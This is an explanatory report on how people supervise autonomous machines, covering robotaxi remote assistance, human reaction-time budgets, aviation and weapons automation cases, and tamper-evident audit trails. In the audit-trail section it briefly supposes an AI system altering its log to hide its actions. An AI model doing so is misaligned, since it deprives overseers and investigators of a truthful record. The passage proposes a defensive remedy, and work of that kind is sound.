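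The update also deals only with power cuts. On 18 November 2026, a storm flooded streets in San Francisco, and several robotaxis got stuck and held up traffic. Waymo paused its service again, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. Cars that can handle a dark signal still had trouble with deep water, and the next shared failure may have another cause. Extra staff are a more general remedy, because people who can answer questions about traffic lights can usually answer questions about floods.

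Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the blackout was an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. In the table, parking half the fleet early helps more than doubling the staff. Waymo seems to have moved towards this approach by November. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) reports that the company tracked the storm beforehand and reduced its fleet before pausing service at about 11 a.m. Zoox also takes cars out of service when its remote staff are stretched.

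Deciding to withdraw a fleet is the kind of slow, large-scale supervision that Shneiderman wants from his regional centres. It needs only a few people, who don't have to answer hundreds of questions a minute. They need a view of the whole city, which an agent answering one car's question doesn't need, and the authority to stop a profitable service on a busy Saturday before Christmas.

### Rules on staffing and response time

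A few governments regulate remote supervision, and they mostly avoid saying how many machines one person may have.

California has the most specific time limit. Since 1 July 2026, a 2024 state law, AB 1777, has required robotaxi companies to provide a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. In December 2025, one dispatcher waited more than 50 minutes. The limit does not cover requests from the cars themselves, so a company could meet it and still leave cars waiting. San Francisco's fire department says that remote staff sometimes cannot move a car even when they answer. After the blackout, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles said that it was drafting rules to make remote drivers meet high standards of safety and responsiveness. Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance.

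According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles, but have since relaxed the rule. At that ratio, the 800 cars in the example would have had 267 agents, more than enough for the blackout. The full fleet of 3,000 cars would have had 1,000 agents, of whom 25 would be busy on an ordinary day.

German law has required driverless vehicles to have a "technical supervisor" since 2021. This person can approve a manoeuvre the vehicle proposes or switch off its driving system. The supervisor does not have to watch continuously, because the vehicle must be able to reach a fallback state without help. The law sets out the supervisor's duties but does not limit how many vehicles one supervisor may oversee.

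Ships and drones raise the same issue. In 2025, the International Maritime Organization, the UN shipping agency, planned to adopt a voluntary code for autonomous ships in 2026 and to have a binding one in force in 2032. It has agreed that every such ship should have a human master, who may be ashore but must be able to intervene. In August 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration proposed Part 108, a rule for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. A company delivering packages under the simpler of the rule's two kinds of approval could have up to 100 drones in the air. That limit applies to the company and gives little indication of how many drones each employee may oversee.

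The reluctance to fix a ratio is understandable, because a safe number for cars that need help once an hour is far too high for cars that need it every three minutes, and the same cars can go from one rate to the other in an afternoon. Regulators could instead test how well a company responds. Koopman argues that a company which mishandles a blackout should have to prove that it can handle an earthquake. For remote assistance, part of that proof could simply be to have several hundred parked cars send requests at the same moment, without warning the staff, and measure how long the last one waits.

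## When is there too little time for a human decision?

A robotaxi at a dark traffic light can wait two minutes for advice, though this causes a traffic jam, but if a child runs out in front of it, even two seconds may be too long. Shneiderman makes an exception for machines that must act before anyone could step in, and runtime assurance exists largely to make such machines safe. Both sides therefore accept some autonomy without live supervision. They still need a way to tell which machines qualify, because lack of time can also be used as an excuse for leaving people out.

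### The time budget

A person can make a decision only if every step of it fits into the time before harm becomes unavoidable:

link delay + noticing + understanding + deciding + acting < time until harm is unavoidable

The link delay is the time pictures take to reach a distant supervisor plus the time a command takes to get back. The time available runs out before the harm happens. A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with brakes that can slow it by 7.5 metres per second every second, needs 15 metres to stop. Once a pedestrian is closer than that, braking cannot prevent the collision, even though the car is still up to a second away at its current speed.

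Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second. If a remote driver has a link delay of 0.3 seconds and takes 1.2 seconds to react, the car travels 22.5 metres before it starts to brake. With an onboard system that needs 0.2 seconds, it travels only 3 metres.

| Distance to pedestrian | Time until harm is unavoidable | Remote driver (needs 1.5 s) | Onboard system (needs 0.2 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
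| 60 m | 3.0 s | Stops 22.5 m short | Stops 42 m short |
| 40 m | 1.7 s | Stops 2.5 m short | Stops 22 m short |
| 30 m | 1.0 s | Hits at 38 km/h | Stops 12 m short |
| 20 m | 0.3 s | Hits at 54 km/h | Stops 2 m short |

Designers can change both how much time an intervention needs and how much time is available. At 10 mph, Tesla's limit for remote driving, the same remote driver could stop the car within about 8 metres. Driverless trains scan further ahead as they go faster, which gives them more time. So when a designer says that a person would be too slow, it's worth asking whether the machine could go slower or detect hazards from further away.

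### How long people take to take over

The figure of 1.2 seconds applies to a remote driver who is already driving. Someone who was doing something else must first look up, work out what is happening and get hold of the controls. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies, most of them in simulators, of people taking over from automated cars. The 520 mean take-over times averaged 2.72 seconds. If a remote supervisor took that long, with the same link delay as before, the car would travel 45 metres before braking and 60 metres before it stopped.

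The mean times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, but much of that range reflects how much time people had. The slowest group received a 60-second countdown and had no reason to hurry. On average, people took 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in relaxed ones. Comparisons within the same study better show what slows people down.

| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time |
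|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert and doing nothing else | 1.19 s slower |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster |
| A request to take over, compared with none | 0.58 s faster |
| A request by sound or vibration, compared with a visual one only | 1.41 s faster |

The results for closed eyes and for sound or vibration come from five or fewer studies each. The gain from a second takeover supports Loft's point about studies that stage several failures in one session. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, a newer review of 51 studies, also found that alerts help, but it estimated that they shorten takeover by about 65%, whereas a reduction of 0.58 seconds is only about a fifth of the average time.

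A designer who allows 2.72 seconds will leave many people too little time. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individual drivers can be much slower than the mean, and that these are the drivers who crash. Suppose, for illustration, that drivers take 2.7 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2, and that their times follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses. About 42% would miss a deadline of 2.7 seconds. A deadline of 5 seconds would give 95% of them enough time, and 6.6 seconds would be enough for 99%.

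These figures cover only the start of a takeover, up to the moment the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button, whether or not that was the right thing to do. Earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues cite judged less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and about 10 seconds adequate.

### Machines that cannot wait

A person waiting for a light takes about 0.2 seconds to press a button after it comes on. That is too slow for a human to control several familiar devices. The times below are typical engineering figures and vary by design.

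| Device | How fast it works | Why a person cannot do it |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag | Inflates within about 0.05 s of the start of a crash | The simplest human reaction takes four times as long |
| Anti-lock brakes | Adjust brake pressure up to about 15 times a second | Nobody can pump a pedal that fast, or release one wheel at a time |
| Grid protection relay | With its circuit breaker, cuts off a short circuit in about 0.1 s | Generators can fall out of step with the grid within a fraction of a second |
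| Automatic emergency braking | Brakes with roughly one or two seconds left | The driver has usually failed to react already |
| Implanted defibrillator | Delivers a shock within about 10 to 20 s | The patient may be unconscious and help is minutes away |

Automatic emergency braking leaves the driver some time to act. UN Regulation 152, which covers these systems in cars, requires a warning at least 0.8 seconds before the brakes come on, where the danger can be foreseen that early. This is far less than the average takeover time even in urgent situations, so the warning mostly helps drivers who are nearly ready to brake anyway, and the car brakes for the others.

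A defibrillator has plenty of time to act by a computer's standards, but human control is unsuitable because nobody qualified is there to decide whether to give a shock. The chance of surviving a cardiac arrest falls by roughly 7 to 10% with every minute without a shock, and a doctor in a control centre would have to notice one cardiac arrest while monitoring thousands of patients.

A relay can also act quickly when there is no hurry. In the 2003 blackout, the US-Canadian task force found that the relay on the Sammis-Star line had responded to an overload as if it were a short circuit. A short circuit must be disconnected within a fraction of a second, but an overloaded line usually takes minutes to heat up and sag, which might have given operators time to shed load. NERC, the grid reliability body, later adopted a standard requiring that relay settings not interfere with operators' ability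 to take corrective action.

### The half-hour rule in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers instead decided in advance how long a plant must stay safe without action by its operators. Under *Early initiation of safety systems*, guidance from Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, the safety systems that respond to a fast-acting fault should need no help from operators for about 30 minutes.

To apply the rule, engineers take a fault, such as a burst pipe, and calculate what happens if the crew do nothing for half an hour. If the reactor stays safe, they may rely on operators for any action needed after that. If it doesn't, they have to automate the action needed in that time or change the plant. Operators may still act sooner, but engineers cannot assume this in the safety analysis.

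In American practice, the time allowed depends more on the action. ANSI/ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) set time criteria for deciding whether designers could leave an action to operators or had to automate it. According to the conference paper *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, these were simple rules for early design, with deliberately generous margins. The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (2019), also covers how plants should validate and track the times they claim.

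Some engineers think 30 minutes is too cautious for minor, frequent faults, since a plant may pay for automatic equipment that its crew would hardly ever need. The earlier stuck-valve cases suggest why regulators are cautious, since the crews took from a few minutes to more than two hours to close off the leak. Automatic equipment must be able to manage the fault alone for at least half an hour, but the crew may still not understand the problem by then.

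ONR also wants operators to be able to start a safety system but not to cancel one that has correctly started. At Three Mile Island, such a block could have kept the emergency pumps running and saved the core. But if the equipment starts a system by mistake, the same block would prevent operators from cancelling it.

Developers of a driverless fleet could take the same approach by stating, and then proving, how long a car can stay safe without an answer from its control centre. Aurora's rule that a truck's safety must not depend on remote assistance in effect requires the truck to stay safe indefinitely without an answer.

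### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American air defence system that can track, classify and fire at incoming missiles automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Shneiderman lists the shootdowns among disasters caused by excessive autonomy, though that description fits one of them better than the other.

On the night of 22 to 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The system sent an electronic query to identify friendly aircraft and got no reply, probably because of a fault in the Tornado's equipment. The Patriot crew's screen showed the aircraft as a missile coming straight at them.

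The crew then had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The board found that they had followed the rules for self-defence. But the criteria for classifying a missile were too broad, and the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The board concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

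This was a human-in-the-loop decision, and the crew had more time than most drivers get. They had time to press the button but little chance to learn anything that would have changed their minds. A time budget has to include time to get independent information, or the person can only repeat the machine's conclusion.

On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after the system falsely reported a ballistic missile. In the usual account, a battalion officer ordered the launchers to be made ready without intending to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so the system fired by itself once the launchers were ready. People had selected automatic mode and readied the launchers, but nobody had decided to attack this target.

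A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks. Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at targets that Patriot defended, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. The task force wanted operators to have more involvement and control, along with better identification of friendly aircraft. Greater operator control could lead to deaths when a battery faces dozens of missiles at once, so the right amount of automation depends on how many missiles and friendly aircraft are in the air.

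### Two sets of instructions over Überlingen

Airliners carry a system called TCAS that detects other aircraft on a collision course and decides whether the pilots should climb or descend. The two aircraft's systems coordinate so that one instructs its crew to climb and the other instructs its crew to descend. Pilots normally carry out the manoeuvre themselves, and the system's designers allow them about five seconds to begin.

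On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying mostly schoolchildren and a DHL cargo Boeing were both flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point near Überlingen, in southern Germany. According to Germany's accident investigators, the controller in Zurich noticed the danger 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew kept following the controller, who repeated his instruction, and the two aircraft collided while both were descending. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

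The controller's instruction alone would probably have prevented the collision. The aircraft collided at about 34,900 feet, so if the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. TCAS alone would also have prevented the collision. The danger arose because the controller and TCAS both had authority to give instructions in the same few seconds.

The controller could not have resolved this in time. TCAS did not relay its instructions to him, and the Boeing's crew reported their descent only 13 seconds before impact, in a message he did not take in. He was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled part of his own conflict warning and the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict and tried to phone him but could not get through.

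The investigators blamed the late response from air traffic control and the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending. They also found that the rules on which instruction to follow were incomplete and partly contradictory. Under international rules, pilots must now follow TCAS even when a controller says otherwise. TCAS directs the pilots in the last half-minute because it has current information about both aircraft, while the controller directs them in the preceding minutes, when a person can still prevent the conflict.

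### The jet that pulls itself up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters makes the same division of time between pilot and automation within one cockpit. It continually predicts the path the jet would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the predicted path is about to touch the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

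A jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system waits until nearly the last moment to pull up, so the pilot has almost all the available time to act. A pilot who is awake and knows where the ground is will normally have pulled up by then, so if the jet is still diving, the pilot is probably unconscious, disoriented or looking elsewhere. The system's designers ranked not causing harm and not getting in the pilot's way above preventing collisions, because pilots would have switched off a system that kept interrupting them.

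According to Service to America Medals, pilots resisted giving up control and feared nuisance alerts until the system saved its first pilot within weeks of installation. Defence Blog notes that the system needs no action from the pilot but has an override. An alert pilot can therefore cancel a false recovery, and a disoriented pilot could also cancel a correct one, though doing so at least takes a deliberate action.

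Popular Science describes two F-16 pilots who passed out over Nevada, about six months apart, from the forces of hard manoeuvring. In the first case, the system took over at a height of about 2,600 feet (800 metres). No supervisor on the ground could have helped, because nobody there would have known the pilot was unconscious until the dive was well under way.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* gives the highest count, crediting the technology with preventing the crashes of 12 F-16s and three F-22s. One of the F-22 pilots had become disoriented over Alaska in June 2020.

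The laboratory also estimates that flying into the ground causes 75% of F-16 deaths and that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. Together, those figures would mean that the system can prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. The rescues are more persuasive than the estimate, because the system fairly clearly saved any pilot who passed out and woke up in a climbing jet.

According to Air Combat Command, engineers flew 103 test flights before the system was installed, with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. The calculation used earlier for car miles gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 560. That is a very good record for a system that acts only when the pilot is otherwise likely to die, although it would be a poor one for an airbag.

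### The four seconds in the 737 MAX

Boeing's MCAS software lowered the nose of the 737 MAX when a sensor indicated that it was too high. It contributed to two crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people. The designers wrongly assumed that people would react fast enough, whereas the usual mistake is to assume that they would be too slow.

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted nose-down movement and correct it within about four seconds. Boeing therefore considered a false MCAS activation in normal flight manageable and gave it a lower hazard rating. That rating allowed Boeing to let MCAS act on a single sensor, with the pilots as the backup. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the manual, so the pilots did not know about the system they were supposed to back up.

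MCAS could turn the horizontal tail by 2.5 degrees at about 0.27 degrees per second. A pilot who responded after four seconds would face a change of about 1.1 degrees, while one who responded after ten seconds would face the full 2.5 degrees. A US congressional investigation found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic.

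When a pilot corrected the nose-down movement, MCAS waited five seconds and pushed the nose down again. On the Indonesian flight, the captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who did not correct it strongly enough. Throughout, the crew also had to deal with false warnings about speed and height. The assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds came from treating the failure as one clear signal, but the crew had to identify it among several.

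In the Ethiopian crash, the pilots diagnosed the problem correctly, but too late for the standard remedy to work. They switched off the electric motor that MCAS used, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the tail back by hand. They apparently switched the motor on again to move the tail, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

MCAS also had more power than it needed. Boeing had added it to make the aircraft handle acceptably at steep angles, which did not require repeatedly overruling the pilot. The corrected version compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts once for each event, and never too strongly for the pilot to counter with the control column.

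### When fast autonomy is justified

The cases can be compared with a simple calculation. Suppose that real emergencies occur at a rate *r* and each does harm *H* if nobody prevents it. The machine prevents a share *a*, and a person would have prevented a share *c* in time. The machine also acts falsely at a rate *f*, doing harm *h* each time. Letting it act alone is better when

*r*(*a* − *c*)*H* > *fh*

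Suppose there are ten emergencies a year, and the machine would prevent nine of them while a person would prevent three. The machine therefore prevents six more emergencies a year. If a false action does a hundredth as much harm as an emergency, 600 false actions a year would cancel out that benefit, but only six would be needed if each did as much harm as an emergency.

The time budget determines *c*, and when it is very short, *c* is close to zero. But this does not settle the matter, because the other terms can still make acting alone a bad idea. They lead to five conditions for fast autonomy:

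- **A narrow task.** Engineers can estimate *a* and *f* for "pull up before hitting the ground". They have much less hope of doing so for "defend this area", where the targets and surroundings keep changing.
- **Trusted sensing.** A machine that must act before anyone can check its data needs some other check, such as a second sensor. A second sensor that fails for the same reason adds little.
- **Limited authority.** The machine should do no more than the emergency requires, and then stop. This limits *h* even when the designers are wrong about *f*.
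- **A tolerable false action.** An unnecessary climb is usually tolerable, although it may not be if another jet is flying just above. Firing a missile at a friendly aircraft is not tolerable, however rarely it happens.
- **People supervising before and after.** They decide where the machine may operate, review its false actions and near misses, and withdraw it when conditions change.

An override helps when the operator has time to use it and knows something the machine does not. It is almost useless on an airbag. Shneiderman's requirements for this class of machine fit the last condition well. They give less weight to the harm from a false action, which is the clearest difference between a ground-avoidance system and a weapon.

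Advocates of assured autonomy could object that the fourth condition is too strict, since an automatic missile defence may save a ship with hundreds of people aboard. The calculation allows for that when *H* is very large and *c* is nearly zero. Whether the ship is alone at sea or under a busy air route still matters, and somebody has to judge which is the case before switching the system on.

### Who says there is no time?

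Critics of fast autonomy object that designers and commanders claim urgency even when they could wait. Everyone agrees that implanted defibrillators must act alone, yet their designers had set them to act too quickly. In MADIT-RIT, a trial of 1,500 patients that reported in 2012, doctors programmed some of the devices to wait 60 seconds before treating a moderately fast heartbeat, instead of the usual 2.5. Many such episodes end by themselves, and patients with the longer delays were about 76% less likely to receive unnecessary treatment than those with the usual settings. Their death rate was also lower, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance. In a third group, whose devices treated only faster heartbeats, the death rate was about 55% lower than with the usual settings, a statistically significant difference.

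Weapons are the most disputed case. A ship's crew may have a few seconds to respond to an incoming missile, but a planned strike on a building may follow days of preparation, and another ten minutes of checking will seldom do much harm. Mobile targets fall in between. A rocket launcher may drive away while somebody checks it, and its next rocket may kill people. Commanders still have some time to decide, however, and they should have to weigh the risk of delay against the chance that the vehicle is something else.

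The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. Supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks" are exempt from that review, as long as they target objects and not people.

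The exemption makes sense as a test of available time, but Patriot seems to fit it, and in 2003 Patriot fired on targets that turned out to have people in them. The directive does add other protections by requiring realistic testing, clear feedback on what the system is doing, and a way to deactivate it. If a weapon cannot finish an attack within the time and area its operators intended, it must stop or get more input from them.

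In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. No public update had appeared by early December. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing categories. These separate weapons that attack only targets an operator has chosen from weapons that choose their own, with or without an operator who can stop them.

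The US military's targeting doctrine has meanwhile moved towards the argument that warfare can be too fast for human decisions. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. It envisages AI starting actions while people monitor, and suggests that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal problems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

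The strongest military reason for speed is that an enemy's machines may act before a human can decide. In missile defence, the same time budget applies, and the enemy determines how much time is available. The argument is less convincing for choosing targets, because a faster enemy does not make a building harder to identify. If both sides respond by removing their own checks, each also gives the other less time to correct a mistake.

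The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill, completed in June, would set stricter requirements: human supervision, a means of stopping an attack and a fail-safe that allows manual control. It would also bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, where the argument that humans are too slow is most dangerous. But the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. It relies on the Pentagon's testing office for realistic tests, and the Pentagon had proposed to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

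The supervision that fast weapons need also looks weak. In October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The ten included tools for identifying targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that six officials reported that their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain these answers. But the Pentagon division that helps teach the department's guidelines on responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and was unlikely to fill the rest.

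## What can an audit trail establish after the event?

An airbag inflates too fast for anyone to supervise, so people have to supervise such machines before and after they act. Afterwards, they depend on an audit trail. Shneiderman also wants audit trails for slower machines, in addition to the live feedback operators get, and compares the trails to aircraft flight recorders.

The most familiar use of an audit trail is to reconstruct an accident. It can also reveal near misses, from which engineers can learn the same lessons without anyone being killed. It can help courts and employers decide who was responsible, and occasionally it lets people undo the harm.

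In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Automated trading made the fall faster, and some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges had a record of every trade, so they could cancel more than 20,000 of them. They cancelled trades at prices at least 60% above or below the share's price at 2.40 pm, so a sale at 55% below that price was not cancelled. Regulators took nearly five months to explain the crash, partly because each market kept its own records. In 2012 they ordered the exchanges to build a single audit trail, and brokers must now keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time.

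A good record can help limit an injury. Doctors can better treat a patient who has received too much morphine from a pain pump if they know the dose. On the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, the console wrongly indicated to technicians that the patient had received no dose.

### A failed handover

Suppose a driverless bus is travelling at 8 metres per second (29 km/h) towards a barrier across its lane. It cannot find a way round and sends a remote operator a request to drive. Here is an invented log of what happens next.

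| Time | Recorded by | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10.0 | Bus | Software 8.3, driving model 41. Front camera detects a barrier 60 m ahead |
| 14:02:10.2 | Bus | Finds no open lane. Requests a remote driver and holds its speed |
| 14:02:10.6 | Console | Shows an alert and the front camera's picture |
| 14:02:13.1 | Console | Operator presses "accept" |
| 14:02:13.3 | Bus | Receives the acceptance and turns automatic driving off |
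| 14:02:15.9 | Console | Display changes from "connecting" to "you have control" |
| 14:02:16.5 | Console | Operator presses the brake pedal |
| 14:02:16.8 | Bus | Receives the command. Pressure sensor confirms that the brakes are on |
| 14:02:17.7 | Bus | Hits the barrier at 16 km/h |

Nobody was driving the bus for 2.6 seconds, because the automation had disengaged while the operator was still looking at the word "connecting" on the display. If the display had changed within 0.3 seconds and the operator had reacted just as quickly, the bus would have stopped with about 16 metres to spare.

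The log contains eight kinds of information, and investigators need all of them.

| If the log leaves out | Investigators cannot tell |
|---|---|
| Synchronised times | How long nobody was driving |
| Sensor inputs | Whether the bus detected the barrier early enough to stop |
| Software and model version | Which other buses have the same fault |
| Internal state | When the bus stopped driving itself |
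| Commands | Whether the order to brake reached the bus late |
| Confirmed effects | Whether the brakes worked |
| What the operator was shown | Whether the operator knew they had control |
| What the operator did | Whether the operator braked or the bus did |

The most harmful omission here would be the record of what the operator was shown. Without it, the log would show that the operator accepted control and then took 3.4 seconds to brake, and the operator would probably be blamed. The display's entries show that the operator braked 0.6 seconds after learning that they had control, and that the fault is in the software.

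The recorded times are useful only if the clocks on the bus and the console agree. If the console's clock were three seconds slow, the display would seem to have changed before the bus gave up control. Investigators could catch an error that large because the alert would also appear to come before the request that caused it, but they might miss a smaller one.

Designers also have to choose what to keep, since camera footage soon fills any memory. Many car recorders save their data only when they detect a crash, so they keep no record of near misses. Waymo's cars hit nothing when they drove into the closed freeway lanes in November 2026, so a recorder triggered only by impact would not have saved the data. Hard braking, requests for remote help and complaints from the public are useful additional triggers.

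### Proving that nobody has changed the log

A company under investigation may be tempted to edit its log. Engineers can make editing detectable with a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short code. The same record always gives the same code, and even a small change gives a different one. In a chained log, each code depends on its own record and the previous code, so a change to one record alters every later code.

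A toy version starts with the code 1. For each record, it multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the record and keeps the last two digits.

| Record | Code | Code if somebody changes 45 to 44 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 19 | 19 |
| 45 | 78 | 77 |
| 30 | 76 | 69 |
| 8 | 40 | 91 |

The last code no longer matches. A forger could fix that by also changing the final record from 8 to 57, which brings the code back to 40. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a change for the functions real systems use, such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible codes.

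However, somebody who controls the whole log can recalculate every code after the change. The company therefore has to lodge its latest code with an outsider, such as a regulator, perhaps once a minute. It then cannot alter anything older than the last lodged code without being caught. The code doesn't reveal what is in the log. If an AI system might alter the log to hide its actions, a separate machine that the system cannot reach should calculate the codes.

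A chained log shows only that a record has not changed since the system wrote it. If the panel at Three Mile Island had fed such a log, the log might have preserved the panel's false indication that the relief valve was closed.

### Flight recorders

Aviation is the best evidence that audit trails are worth having. Airliners carry two recorders. According to The Star's *Jeju Air crash* (2025), their memory sits in a steel or titanium housing that can withstand 3,400 times the force of gravity. The flight data recorder stores at least 88 measurements, and modern ones can store over a thousand more. The cockpit voice recorder usually keeps the last two hours of sound, which regulators are extending to 25 hours. Investigators use the flight data mainly to find out what happened, and the voice recording can sometimes help explain why.

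Air France Flight 447 shows how much flight recorders can add to other evidence. Before it hit the Atlantic in 2009, the aircraft sent 24 automatic maintenance messages, from which French investigators soon worked out that its airspeed readings had disagreed. They could not establish what the pilots had done, or that the stall warning had stopped and started again, until a search team raised the recorders from a depth of about 3,900 metres in May 2011. From the recordings, they learned that one pilot had held the nose up.

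The institutions that use flight recordings matter as much as the recorders. International rules require accident investigators to be independent and to seek ways to prevent future accidents, leaving blame to the courts. Airlines that fly large aircraft must also analyse data from ordinary flights, which can show that crews keep approaching a certain runway too fast. Flying has become far safer since recorders were introduced, but engines, radar and training have also improved, so nobody can say how much the recorders contributed.

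Even in aviation, accident findings often go unpublished. In November 2026, The Straits Times' *Publication of air crash probes falls short, safety advocates say* reported that countries publish final reports, which are generally due within a year, on only about half of the accidents they investigate under international rules. China has still not published one on a China Eastern crash in 2022. Safety advocates said that investigating bodies usually blame a shortage of experts, and that some cases are sensitive because someone may have crashed the aircraft deliberately.

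### Four missing minutes

On 29 December 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 struck birds while approaching Muan, South Korea. It landed on its belly, ran off the runway and hit an embankment, killing 179 of the 181 people on board. According to the Aviation and Railway Accident Investigation Board's *Aviation Accident Preliminary Report* (2025), both recorders stopped at 08:58:50 and the aircraft hit the embankment at 09:02:57, so the last 4 minutes and 7 seconds before the impact were not recorded.

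The pilots declared an emergency six seconds after the recorders stopped. Investigators had to estimate that time by matching the recorders' data with the control tower's, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Jeju Hanggong Chamsa' Passenger Plane's Black Box Stopped 1 Minute After Bird*. The aircraft's position broadcasts ended at the same moment as the recordings. AVweb's *Last Four Minutes Of CVR, FDR Data Missing From Jeju Crash* says this supports the theory that the aircraft had lost electrical power.

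Safety investigators had known about this weakness for 25 years. After several similar failures, the NTSB recommended backup power that would keep voice recorders running for ten minutes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required it only on aircraft built from 2010, and the Jeju Air jet was built some months before that. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the FAA thought fitting it to older aircraft would cost too much. South Korea's own 2018 rule exempted aircraft already in the country, and The Korea Times (2025) reports that this one arrived in 2017. More than half of the 101 aircraft of this type flying in Korea had no backup supply.

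The gap covers the period when a recording would be most useful. In July 2025, Korean media reported that investigators believed the crew had shut down the less damaged engine by mistake. The pilots' union and the victims' families objected, and investigators cancelled a planned release of their findings. A switch in the wreckage can show which engine somebody turned off, but the missing voice recording might have shown which engine the pilots thought they were turning off, and why.

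Investigators could still learn a good deal without it. Paik (2026) reports in *Jeju Air jet in deadly crash moving up to 374 kilometers per* that a computer simulation found the aircraft would have slid to a stop with no deaths if the structure holding the landing antenna had not been in its way. This may be the most useful lesson of the crash, because airports can replace such structures with ones that break on impact. Families had asked for the study but not received it, and its findings became public only when journalists obtained them in January 2026.

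### Who gets to see the record

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had excellent data on its worst crash. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then pulled over to the side of the road with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). Engineers later established from the data that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and its software had responded by moving it out of traffic.

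Many Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the time the company met regulators the next day, but staff did not mention it at the meeting. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that they had meant regulators to see it in the video, which they played over a poor internet connection. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had not seen the dragging, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Cruise had also left the dragging out of written reports to the federal road safety regulator. In 2024 it agreed to pay that regulator $1.5 million, and then admitted to filing a false report and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December.

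Regulators needed their own complete copy of the record. A chain of codes would have made no difference, because nobody altered the record. The legal minimum would not have been enough either, since California requires driverless cars to store sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, and the dragging happened after the collision.

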